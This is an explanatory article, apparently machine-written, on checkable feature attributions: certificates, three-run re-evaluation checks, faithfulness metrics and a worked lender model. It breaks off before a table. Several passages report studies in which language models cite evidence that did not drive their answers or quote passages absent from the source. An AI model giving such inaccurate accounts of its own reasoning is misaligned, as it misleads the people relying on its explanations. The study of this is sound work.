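# Verifiable explanations: how a third party can check a claimed feature attribution

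## What is a checkable explanation, and who needs one?

A feature attribution is a claim about how much each part of an input contributed to one prediction of a machine-learning model, or about which parts mattered. These parts, called features, might be income, age and missed payments in a loan application, or patches of pixels in a photograph. The company that runs the model normally computes the attribution too, and the person who receives it usually has to take it on trust. A checkable explanation adds an exact claim about the model, plus data that let an outsider confirm the claim without redoing the work behind it. Such explanations are useful to people who contest automated decisions and to the regulators and courts that hear their complaints.

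### A lender's model

Suppose a lender's model takes four yes-or-no features:

| Feature | Value 1 | Value 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | missed a payment | no missed payment |
| B | no guarantor | has a guarantor |
| C | applied online | applied in person |
| D | owns a home | does not own a home |

The model rejects an applicant if A ∧ (B ∨ ¬D), meaning that it rejects anyone who has missed a payment unless they have both a guarantor and a home. C does not affect the decision.

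One applicant, with the values (1, 1, 1, 1), missed a payment, has no guarantor, applied online and owns her home. The model rejects her. It accepts the baseline applicant used for comparison, (0, 0, 0, 0), who missed no payments, has a guarantor, applied in person and doesn't own a home.

Which features produced the rejection? The natural test is to remove some and see whether the prediction survives. But most models can't run with a blank in the input, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, point out, so removing a feature really means putting something else in its place. They found 26 explanation methods that work this way and differ partly in what they put there. Write *x_S* for the features one keeps and *f* for the model. There are three main replacement rules:

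- A fixed baseline value. The prediction for the kept features is *f*(*x_S*, *r*), where *r* holds the baseline values of the rest. For images, *r* is often plain grey.
- Random values. The prediction is now an average, E[*f*(*x_S*, *Z*)], with *Z* drawn from some distribution. (Which distribution is a further choice. One can draw the missing values independently of the kept ones, or only from people who resemble the applicant on the kept features.)
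- Every possible value. There is no averaging here, only a yes-or-no question: does *f*(*x_S*, *z*) equal the original prediction for all *z*?

Even in a model this small, the truth of the claim "the missed payment alone was enough" depends on the rule. Under the baseline rule, the claim is true: keeping only A, the missed payment, changes the input to (1, 0, 0, 0), which turns a homeowner into someone without a home, and the model still rejects. If fair coins set the other features, the claim is mostly true, since the model rejects three times in four. Under the rule of every possible value, it is false, since an applicant with a missed payment, a guarantor and a home gets the loan.

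*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a common attribution method. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results, counting the copies nearest the original most heavily. Its output is a short list of the simple model's weights, positive for features that pushed towards the prediction and negative for features that pushed against it.

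*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought Shapley-value methods together under the name SHAP. These methods score a feature by the weighted average change in the prediction when that feature is added to each possible subset of the others. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction.

If rejection counts as 1 and acceptance as 0, the rejected applicant's Shapley scores against the baseline above are 5/6 for the missed payment, 1/3 for the missing guarantor, 0 for applying online and −1/6 for owning a home.

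### Why the applicant may not take the lender's word

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In a cooperative setting, such as engineers debugging their own model, the people who produce and read the explanation want the same thing. In an adversarial setting, such as a bank refusing a loan, their interests conflict. The customer may want to argue that the refusal was discriminatory, and the bank knows this, so it has a reason to give whichever explanation is hardest to contest.

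This matters more because, as Bordt and colleagues argue, a complicated model's decision has no single true explanation, since there is no mathematically unique way to divide a prediction among features. The provider picks the explanation algorithm, its parameters, the model itself and often the reference data, and each choice can change the result.

The choice of baseline can change which features get high scores in the lender's model. Suppose we replace the baseline (0, 0, 0, 0) with (1, 0, 0, 1), an accepted applicant who also missed a payment but has a guarantor and a home. The missed payment's Shapley score drops from 5/6 to 0, because both applicants missed a payment, and the missing guarantor gets the full score of 1. Both lists are correct Shapley calculations, so a lender that would rather not discuss how it treats missed payments can send the second list without saying anything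 false.

Bordt and colleagues found the same freedom on real data. On a standard German credit dataset with 20 features, a common type of model allowed more than 100 different counterfactual explanations (statements like "you would have received the loan had your income been higher") for each person. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when they made the same prediction for a patient.

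An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract of €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her creditworthiness too low. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight in her score, a feature attribution that she had no means of testing. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should get the data about her that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. The expert also thought the agency should provide a list of scores it had computed by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information.

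That is close to handing over the model. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a compromise. People are entitled to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision, and the algorithm alone doesn't count as one. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the material to an authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

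Legal rights to an explanation are spreading, but they do not by themselves give people a way to check whether the explanation is accurate. Since 20 November 2026, Latvians refused credit by an automated system can demand a clear explanation and a review involving a human, according to bb.lv's *Отказ в кредите теперь необходимо объяснять* (2026). The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that Colorado has adopted rules requiring extra disclosures within 30 days of an adverse automated decision. The underlying act takes effect in January 2027, though a federal court has restricted its enforcement for now.

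Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) proved in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that customers who pool their decisions and explanations to look for contradictions can need an impractically large number of cases. A method like LIME describes the model only in a small region around one input, so an auditor needs several customers in the same region to compare the description with the decisions. With many features, those regions often hold an exponentially small share of the population. The auditor therefore needs something beyond decisions and explanations, such as access to the model.

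Bordt and colleagues would reply that an examiner with that access should ignore the explanations and test the model directly. This seems right for a regulator who wants to know whether a bank discriminates, but it is less convincing for a single applicant who was refused a loan. Finding a change to her application that would have got her the loan may take a long search, while confirming one that someone else has found takes a single run of the model.

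### Certificates

Arithmetic has a familiar example of that gap between finding an answer and confirming it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a person a while, but checking that 89 and 97 work takes one multiplication.

The claim here is that 8,633 isn't prime, and the pair of factors is the *witness*, the data that make the check possible. Together, the claim and witness form a *certificate*. The *prover* makes the claim and supplies the witness, and the *verifier* uses the witness to check the claim. The verifier doesn't need to know how the prover found the factors, which could have been by a lucky guess.

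The lender might claim that the rejected applicant would have got the loan with a guarantor. The witness is the changed input (1, 0, 1, 1), and the verifier runs the model on it once and sees that it accepts. Or the lender might claim that the values of A and B guarantee rejection whatever C and D are. The witness is then the subset {A, B}, and the verifier can try all four combinations of C and D. With 30 free features instead of two, there would be over a billion combinations, so checking a claim can take a lot of computation even when the witness is short.

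Software engineers have long used certificates, mostly to guard against honest mistakes. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes a program, added to the software library LEDA in 1991, that decides whether a network can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent the maintainers a drawing, with no crossings, of a network that the program had declared impossible to draw that way. The maintainers took days to find the bug. They then extended the program to also produce a witness whenever it declared a network impossible to draw without crossings.

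A check needs two guarantees. *Completeness* means that the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects a false claim, whatever the prover does. Each may hold always or only with high probability. Either is trivial to get alone, since a verifier can accept everything to be complete or reject everything to be sound.

Soundness is also easy to lose by accident. One of LEDA's checkers checked answers to the problem of pairing off as many people as possible, with nobody in two pairs. Alkassar and colleagues mention that a published version did not test whether anybody was in two pairs, so it could have accepted a wrong answer.

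*Checking effort* is the work left to the verifier. Without a limit on it, every attribution would count as checkable, because anyone with the model and enough computing power could recompute it. Recomputing exact Shapley scores for 20 features means going through about a million subsets. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, study a related problem, attribution to training examples instead of input features, where one well-known attribution required training three million networks. In their protocol, the number of models the verifier retrains grows as 1/ε², where ε is the error it will tolerate, and doesn't depend on the number of training examples.

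Their guarantees are a little looser than the ones above, since attribution scores are estimates. If both sides follow the protocol, the verifier very probably gets scores within ε of the best possible. If the prover cheats, even with unlimited computing power, the verifier very probably either aborts or still gets scores that good. An honest prover can still fail when its own estimate is less accurate than ε, which limits how strict the verifier can be in practice.

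An explanation certificate covers one claim about one prediction, whereas a faithfulness metric usually grades an attribution method by averaging over many inputs. More common certificates cover a model's accuracy or calibration. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) describes a reliable model and a compromised one that looked identical on every certificate of this common kind but differed on a certificate of their explanations. According to the paper, tools for certifying explanations barely exist.

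### Three things a certificate might establish

A certificate might establish that the provider ran a named method correctly. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) does this for LIME, using cryptographic proofs that keep the model secret. The proof shows the customer that the lender used the model it had committed to in advance and ran LIME as specified. For small neural networks, the lender needed at most 1.5 minutes to produce a proof, and the customer 0.12 seconds to check it. The proof doesn't show whether LIME's weights describe the model well near the customer's application.

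Or it might establish that a stated fact about the model is true, regardless of how the provider found it. The lender's claim about A and B is an example. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) uses a verification program to sort a neural network's input features into those it can prove don't affect the prediction, those where it finds a change that alters the prediction, and those it can't decide.

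The strongest certificate would show that the explanation is the best of its kind, for example the smallest subset of features that guarantees the rejection, or the scores with the least error.

These do not always occur together. With the baseline (1, 0, 0, 1), a lender could give a valid proof that it computed the Shapley scores correctly, and the applicant's missed payment would score 0, even though she would have got the loan if she had not missed the payment. Conversely, a lender that guessed {A, B} without running any method would still be right that these features guarantee the rejection. {A, B, C} also guarantees it, so a certificate for that set would pass, but a casual reader might wrongly infer that applying online did some harm.

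Karchmer and colleagues give an example where the difference costs money. Suppose a company pays people for their training data in proportion to attribution scores. It computes the scores correctly, then halves them all to halve its payments. A verifier who measures how well the halved scores predict the model's behaviour might find an error of 0.22 and accept it as tolerable. The measurement is correct, but it doesn't show that other scores would have had an error of 0.022. To catch the company, the verifier has to compare the company's scores with the best possible ones without computing the best ones itself.

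Which explanation is "best" also depends on the replacement rule. For the rejected applicant, the smallest subset that preserves the rejection is {A} under the baseline rule and {A, B} under the rule that considers every possible value. A lender could certify either as the smallest, but the applicant would learn only from {A, B} that a guarantor would have changed the outcome.

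## How does a check by re-evaluation work?

Anyone who has a model can test many claims about it by re-evaluation, which means running the model and checking its output. Suppose a lender attributes an applicant's rejection to her missed payment. A verifier can run the lender's model on her application with only the missed payment kept, then with only the missed payment removed, and compare the resulting decisions.

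### What the certificate contains

With 1 for rejection and 0 for approval, a minimal certificate for the rejected applicant would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Model | hash of the model file |
| Input | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Subset *S* | {A}, the missed payment |
| Replacement rule | baseline (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Claimed output on the full input | 1 |
| Claimed output on *S* alone | 1 |
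| Claimed output without *S* | 0 |
| Tolerance | 0 |

The subset is the witness, and the three outputs make up the claim.

A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. The verifier hashes its own copy of the model and compares. This matters because a subset that works on one model often fails on a near-twin. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, kept only the 5% of pixels in each photograph that best preserved one network's prediction. That network still classified 94.8% of the photographs correctly. A second network of the same design, trained on the same data from a different random start, managed 25.8%. (A matching hash doesn't show that the lender used this model for the actual decision. For that, the lender has to commit to a model in advance.)

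The replacement rule determines how much work the verifier has to do. With a fixed baseline, each output takes one run. With random values, the claimed output is an average, so the verifier has to draw many replacements and run the model on each. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,060 runs are enough to estimate the true rejection rate to within 0.05 with 99% confidence. If the rule covers every possible value, the verifier usually needs a proof instead.

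The check allows a tolerance because most models output a number, such as a probability, that can differ slightly between machines. But with a large tolerance, the check can miss a changed decision. Suppose the lender rejects at 0.50 or above and claims an output of 0.51. A tolerance of 0.02 would accept a true output of 0.49, which is an approval. The verifier should therefore compare the decisions as well as the numbers.

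### Three runs of the model

Write *x* for the input, *r* for the baseline, *x_S* for the features in the subset and *x_−S* for the rest. Once the hash matches, the verifier makes three runs:

1. The full run, *f*(*x*). The model rejects (1, 1, 1, 1), so there is a rejection to explain.
2. The keep-only run, *f*(*x_S*, *r*). Keeping A and resetting the rest gives (1, 0, 0, 0), which the model also rejects.
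3. The removal run, *f*(*x_−S*, *r*). Resetting only A gives (0, 1, 1, 1), and the model approves.

All three outputs match the claimed ones, so the certificate for {A} passes. The verifier computes every output itself, so for a deterministic model and a fixed baseline the check is complete and sound with certainty, up to the tolerance, though the prover can still choose which true claim to make.

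That choice is still wide. Of the 16 possible subsets of the four features, six pass. Some examples:

| Subset | Kept alone | Removed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {A} | reject | approve | pass |
| {B} | approve | approve | fail |
| {A, B} | reject | approve | pass |
| {A, C} | reject | approve | pass |
| {A, D} | approve | approve | fail |
| {A, B, C, D} | reject | approve | pass |

{B} shows why removal isn't enough on its own. Giving the applicant a guarantor would get her the loan, but the keep-only run shows that the model doesn't reject people merely for lacking one.

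The keep-only run isn't enough on its own either. Suppose the lender had used (1, 0, 0, 0) as the baseline, which the model rejects. The model would then also reject an input that keeps only C, the online application, and the lender could present C as sufficient. But removing C also leaves the rejection in place, so the removal run shows that the rejection doesn't require C.

The failure of {A, D} is more surprising, since {A} passes and {A, D} keeps more of the application. It fails because the baseline supplies a guarantor and keeping D supplies a home, and the model requires both from someone who has missed a payment. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a subset without this problem super-sufficient, meaning that it and every larger subset containing it keep the prediction within a margin ε of the original.

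The same paper defines necessity more strictly than the removal run tests it. Removing the subset must bring the output within ε of the average prediction for the baseline, whereas the removal run only has to match the claimed output, which might be only slightly lower than the original. {A} meets the stricter definition here because the model outputs 0 both for the baseline and for the application without A.

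### Sufficient input subsets

The clearest existing explanations of this form are the sufficient input subsets of Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*. Let *f* be the model's confidence in a decision and τ the confidence at which it makes that decision. The method replaces the features outside a subset with their average values in the data, and looks for separate, non-overlapping subsets that satisfy three conditions:

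- Each subset, kept alone, has a confidence of at least τ.
- No smaller subset inside it reaches τ.
- With all the subsets removed together, the confidence falls below τ.

The verifier checks the first condition with a keep-only run and the last with a removal run on the whole collection. In one beer review, the method found three separate groups of words, each enough for the model to predict a positive opinion of the aroma. Removing only the first group didn't change the prediction, because the other two remained. A certificate claiming that this removal changes the prediction would fail, even though the first group is sufficient. To show that the prediction depends on these words, a prover would have to list all three groups so that the verifier could remove them together.

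To find a subset, the method removes one feature at a time, always the one whose removal lowers the confidence least, until none are left. It then puts features back, starting with the last one removed, until the confidence reaches τ. On the lender's model, C and D tie for first removal. If the method removes C first, it then removes D, B and A, in that order. Putting A back restores the rejection, so the method returns {A}.

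That search takes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 runs. With *p* features it takes *p*(*p* + 1)/2 runs, and each further subset needs another search. This is impractical for large inputs. A photograph of 299 × 299 pixels has 89,401 features, so finding one subset would take about four billion runs.

For photographs of this size, Carter and colleagues introduced a batched version in their 2020 paper. It uses the gradient to estimate, in a single pass back through the network, how much each pixel affects the confidence, and it removes *k* pixels at a time. The search takes about *p*/*k* gradient evaluations, or roughly 900 when *k* is 100. With ten graphics cards, they processed 32 photographs in one to two minutes.

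Checking that a subset is sufficient takes one run in either case.

Carter and colleagues preferred average values to random ones because sampling takes more computation and gives different results each time. In their experiments, the two kinds of values changed the predictions by roughly the same amount. Their method returns no subset if the average input already reaches τ, so the trick with the rejected baseline fails.

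### What a pass leaves open

A pass establishes only the model's outputs on three inputs, within the tolerance, though people will naturally infer more from it. For the rejected applicant, the inputs are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1).

Passing the check doesn't show that every feature in the subset was needed, because the whole application would pass too. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) points out that keeping the entire input is trivially sufficient, and that larger subsets are generally more likely to suffice. A prover who wants an easy pass can therefore name many features. With one extra run per feature in the subset, the verifier can test whether any single feature could be dropped. The 2018 search likewise guarantees only that no single feature can be dropped from its subsets, so dropping two at once might still leave enough. The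 batched search may return larger subsets.

A subset that passes the check may not be the only explanation. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) describes a review in which "tastes" and "good" suffice for the prediction, and so do "tastes" and "refreshing". After finding the first pair, the search for sufficient input subsets would miss the second, because its subsets can't overlap and both pairs contain "tastes".

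Small details of the search can affect which features it picks. On one network, the pixels that Carter and colleagues' search kept were clustered along the bottom border of the photographs because of the rule for breaking ties between equally unimportant pixels. When they broke ties at random, the pixels moved towards the centre, so the clustering wasn't evidence that the network relies mainly on the bottom border. The batched search found different subsets that were also sufficient, though people could make little sense of the pixels in either case. Passing the check therefore can't show which search the prover ran, or whether it ran one.

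Passing the check also gives no ranking. The certificates for {A, B} and {A, C} contain the same three outputs, although B can determine whether someone gets a loan and C never does.

A pass holds only for the replacement rule in the certificate. If the baseline is (1, 0, 0, 1), the accepted applicant who had also missed a payment, {A} fails both tests. Keeping only A reproduces the baseline, which the model accepts, and removing A changes nothing, so the model still rejects.

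### BlockCert, a working certificate file

For *BlockCert*, Andric (2025) built a certificate file and a tool that checks it. A transformer, the usual design for language models, processes text through a stack of blocks. BlockCert extracts a standalone copy of a block and certifies how closely the copy reproduces the original on a set of prompts, but it doesn't certify which words in a prompt drove the output.

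Each certificate is a JSON file that lists the model's name, the block's number, a description of the prompts, the thresholds, several error measurements, and hashes of the stored weights and other data. A small command-line program recomputes the hashes and measurements, compares them with the recorded ones within a small tolerance, and checks that the measurements justify the label "certified". For the larger models, that label typically required the copy to match the original within a small error, such as 0.01, on at least 94% of tokens (words or pieces of words).

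Such a check is practical on ordinary hardware. Andric tested TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on ten prompts totalling 251 tokens. On a laptop, extracting five blocks took about 30 seconds and replaying the full model took about 16 seconds. This is an easy case, though, because the copies use the original weights, so the only errors come from small numerical differences between two ways of running the same calculation. It also involves no computationally intensive search that the verifier could avoid repeating.

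Andric distinguishes these certificates from proofs because they cover only the prompts tested. The three-run check has the same limit. It could reuse most of the certificates' file format, with the three claimed outputs replacing the error measurements.

### Removing the words a language model cites

People can ask a language model which words led to its answer. The model generates this attribution as it generates any other text, so the words it lists may not be the ones that influenced it. An obvious test is to remove those words and see whether the answer changes.

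*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) tested this check on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, an open model. The model classified social media posts, pairs of sentences and news headlines, then named the one word that had mattered most. The researchers replaced that word with a placeholder and had the model classify the edited text in a separate session. The classification changed in only 12% to 25% of cases, with up to 5,000 texts tested per task.

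The researchers also replaced each word in turn to find the one with the largest effect. On the posts, which the model had to label positive or negative, replacing even that word changed the smaller model's answer only 34% of the time. With two labels, no other single word could do better, so the model's 12% on that task should be compared with 34% rather than 100%. After the researchers trained the models to name the words found this way, the rates across tasks rose to between 20% and 46%, although the smaller model got worse on headlines.

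*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) used both the keep-only run and the removal run. Two language models read clinical trial plans, forecast whether each trial would finish or stop early, and quoted up to five passages as evidence. Between 16% and 19% of the quotations did not appear in the plans, so many certificates built from these answers would have failed before any run.

On 250 plans, Shen deleted the quoted passages that could be found and asked for a new forecast. The model deepseek-v4-flash gave exactly the same probability in 37% of cases, and GPT-5.6-terra did so in 14%. Rounding probably explains part of this, since deepseek-v4-flash only ever used 14 different probabilities. But the comparison with random passages of similar length isn't flattering either:

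| Average change in forecast probability | deepseek-v4-flash | GPT-5.6-terra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quoted passages deleted | 0.152 | 0.109 |
| Random passages deleted | 0.110 | 0.091 |
| Only quoted passages kept | 0.226 | 0.140 |
| Only random passages kept | 0.275 | 0.174 |

The quoted passages mattered more than random ones by both tests, but not by much.

*Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a system built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The system predicts complications and treatment outcomes for children with diabetes, and must cite its evidence as a table of values from the child's medical record. Only four of the 70,246 cited values didn't match the record.

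The researchers then hid parts of 110 records and reran the prediction. Leaving only the cited values visible moved the predicted probability by 0.05 on average. Hiding one cited value rarely moved it by as much as 0.10, but hiding the ten highest-ranked values moved it by 0.32, compared with 0.065 for ten random values. The predictions seem to depend on many overlapping pieces of evidence, like the three groups of words in the beer review, so testing the citations one at a time would have made them look irrelevant. However, the system cited about 28 values per record, and a list that long has a good chance of being sufficient anyway.

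None of these tests would directly reveal an influence that the model left out. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) scores such omissions. The model ends its answer with a line listing the outside information it relied on, and the score depends on whether the line is right about each piece. A prover can do well on a sufficient-subset test just by naming more features, but here listing everything earns 0.50, the same as listing nothing or guessing.

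A language model can also supply a contrastive witness, a changed input that gives a different prediction, by editing the text itself. Running the model once more on the edited text shows whether the prediction changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that changed the prediction.

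*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of this kind don't suit language models' explanations of themselves, since removing even a comma can unexpectedly change the output. A certificate would still be true, because the model did produce the outputs it lists, but this sensitivity weakens the inference that the removed words mattered. Shen's results support this concern, since deleting random passages moved the forecasts nearly as far as deleting the quoted ones. A certificate for a language model would be more informative if it included a fourth run, with a random passage of the same length removed from the input. The verifier should choose that passage, since a prover could pick one it already knows is harmless to remove.

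## How does checking one explanation differ from measuring faithfulness?

Faithfulness metrics also use keep-only and removal runs, but they usually score an attribution method by its average result over many inputs. Whether that average is good or poor, the method's certificate for a particular applicant can be true or false.

### The standard metrics

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that labels the film review "I like this movie. The acting is great." positive with a confidence of 0.7. An attribution method highlights some of the words, and without them the model's confidence in "positive" falls to 0.4. This drop of 0.3 is the *comprehensiveness* of the highlighted words.

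DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed this metric and a companion, *sufficiency*, for a benchmark of seven text datasets. If *f* is the model's confidence in its original prediction and *S* is the set of highlighted words, then:

- Comprehensiveness is *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x_−S*). Higher is better, since removing important words should lower the confidence.
- Sufficiency is *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x_S*). Lower is better, since the important words should support the prediction on their own. If the highlighted words alone gave a confidence of 0.6, sufficiency would be 0.1.

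Many methods score every word instead of highlighting a few. For these, ERASER either takes the *k* highest-scoring words, where *k* is the average number that human annotators marked in that dataset, or averages the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. With that averaging, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 on film reviews, compared with 0.058 for random scores.

For images, the usual metrics are the *deletion* and *insertion* curves, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced. Rank the *d* features from most to least important and let *T_i* be the top *i*. Deletion removes features in that order, insertion adds them in that order to an empty input, and each score is roughly the average height of the resulting curve:

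- Deletion is (1/*d*) Σ *f*(*x_−T_i*, *r*), summed over *i* from 1 to *d*. Lower is better.
- Insertion is (1/*d*) Σ *f*(*x_T_i*, *r*), summed in the same way. Higher is better.

The Shapley scores for the rejected applicant rank her features A, B, C, D. That order gets a perfect 0 for deletion and a perfect 1 for insertion against the baseline (0, 0, 0, 0). Moving D, her home, into second place leaves deletion at 0 but lowers insertion to 0.75, because a homeowner with a missed payment and the baseline's guarantor gets the loan.

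Papers define the deletion curve differently. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) defines one that removes the least important features first and measures how far the output has moved. If the deletion and insertion curves use the same replacement rule, this deletion curve is the insertion curve traced backwards, and the areas under the two add up to 1. Petsiuk and colleagues' version removes the most important features first, so it provides information that the insertion curve doesn't.

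The last of the standard metrics, *remove-and-retrain* or ROAR, comes from Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. It has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the top *t*% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
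4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The researcher repeats this for several values of *t*, and the best method is the one whose removals lower accuracy most. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and each *t* to average out chance differences. The three basic gradient-based methods they tested did no better than removing random pixels.

### The same arithmetic in a certificate

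A certificate for the film review would list the highlighted words and the claimed outputs: 0.7 for the full text, 0.6 for those words alone and 0.4 without them. The verifier does the three runs described earlier and compares the results with these values. If the run without the highlighted words gives 0.55 instead of 0.4, the certificate fails. A benchmark would record a comprehensiveness of 0.15 for the same explanation, without accepting or rejecting it.

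An average doesn't show whether any prediction changed. In one of Hsia and colleagues' tests on film reviews, LIME had an average comprehensiveness of 0.38, the best of four methods. Suppose the model's confidence had started at 0.95 on every review. The average would be 0.38 if confidence fell to 0.57 on all of them, which would leave every label the same, or if it fell to zero on 40% of the reviews and did not change on the rest. Someone who received one of those explanations would want to know which group their review was in.

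(One could certify the average itself. A drop in confidence can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality a verifier would need about 4,240 randomly chosen inputs to estimate the mean drop to within 0.05 with 99% confidence. This would still say nothing definite about a single applicant.)

A comprehensiveness score of 0.3 is also hard to interpret alone, because it is good or bad only relative to other methods' scores on the same model. A verifier can check whether the model's confidence falls from 0.7 to 0.4, as claimed, without comparing the result with another method.

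Checking one explanation also requires more protection against a dishonest explainer than measuring faithfulness does. A researcher running a benchmark usually computes both the explanations and the scores. They may want their own method to win, but the test set fixes which inputs count. A lender answering a complaint can send whichever explanation suits it, so the check has to be sound. A published average faithfulness score for the lender's method doesn't protect the applicant, because it doesn't show that the applicant's explanation came from that method.

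The replacement rule is a shared convention in a benchmark, but in a certificate the prover chooses it and has to state it. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues replaced pixels with a constant value, because the network could often fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred image, which gave every method a higher score. These choices are sensible for comparing methods, but Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, warn that different baselines, regions or removal orders can change the outcome.

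Under US law, lenders who refuse credit must state the "principal reasons", but the official guidance requires no particular method, according to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. One example in the guidance compares the applicant with the average of people at or just above the passing score, and another with the average of all applicants. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a third comparison, with an approved reference profile. A certificate could use any of these comparisons, and the applicant could at least see which one it used.

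### A good average and a false claim

Suppose the lender tests two attribution methods on 100 rejected applicants, all of whom missed a payment and have no guarantor. Ninety of them own a home. The first method always names B, the missing guarantor, and the second names one of the four features at random. The baseline is again (0, 0, 0, 0), so removing B gives the applicant a guarantor.

| Average comprehensiveness | 90 homeowners | 10 others | All 100 |
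| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always names B | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Names a random feature | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.475 |

The first method wins easily. But for one of the ten applicants without a home, with the values (1, 1, 1, 0), its explanation implies that a guarantor would have got him the loan. The verifier runs the model on (1, 0, 1, 0) and it still rejects him, so the claim is false.

Suppose the random method happens to pick A, the missed payment, for the same man. Removing A gives (0, 1, 1, 0), which the model accepts, and keeping only A gives (1, 0, 0, 0), which it rejects. The certificate passes even though the method chose A at random.

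The metric is still useful to the lender, which has to choose a method before it knows who will complain. The lender should waste less time on failed certificates if it picks a method with a high average. For the applicant, a high average is at most a reason to expect the certificate to pass, and running the check shows whether it does.

### Inputs the model has never seen

Metrics and certificates share a problem. An input with features removed may look unlike anything in the training data. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a network could mistake an oval patch of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon. The output then reflects the patch's shape as well as its content.

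The effect can be large. Hooker and colleagues replaced 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The accuracy of a network trained on the original photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained from scratch on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. So most of the information needed to label the photographs was still there, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on photographs like these.

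This can make a bad attribution look good. Hooker and colleagues built a dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features without retraining, as if the ranking had identified informative ones. When they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until all 12 were gone.

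Retraining helps a benchmark separate the effects of lost information from those of strange inputs, but it doesn't help a certificate, because the retrained model isn't the one that made the decision. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different model from the one being explained, and Hsia and colleagues make the same objection. In the lender's case, the retrained model would have a different hash and might use different features. Suppose the application form also recorded late fees, which nearly everyone with a missed payment has paid. A model retrained without the missed-payment feature could use the fees instead and reject almost the same people. Accuracy would barely change, even if the original model had relied on the missed payment alone.

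Other remedies leave the model unchanged. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) proposes filling the removed parts of a photograph with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, so the result looks natural. A certificate could do this too, but it would have to specify the generator and its random seed, and the verifier would need to run the generator as well as the model being explained. The prover should not be able to choose the seed, because some fillings will support its claim better than others.

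For text, some researchers use "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In soft sufficiency, each word's attribution score, between 0 and 1, is the probability of keeping that word. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this can favor methods that give higher scores overall. Suppose one method gives three words the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both rank the words the same way, but the first keeps 2.4 words on average and the second 0.6, so the first can get a better sufficiency score just by keeping more of the text. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to whatever power makes the expected share of kept words equal across methods. After the correction, no method was consistently best on soft sufficiency.

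A certificate that relies on strange inputs can still be true, but it supports weaker conclusions about the original decision. This seems less serious for the lender's model, where every combination of the four features could describe a real applicant, than for a photograph that is 90% grey.

### How reliable are the metrics?

If faithfulness metrics measured one underlying quality, they should mostly agree, and perfect explanations should get perfect scores. Neither holds.

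Shanklin and colleagues constructed a small model with four yes-or-no features, the input (1, 1, 1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0, 0, 0), and compared three explanations that each pick out two features. Rescaled so that the model's output is a probability, the scores are:

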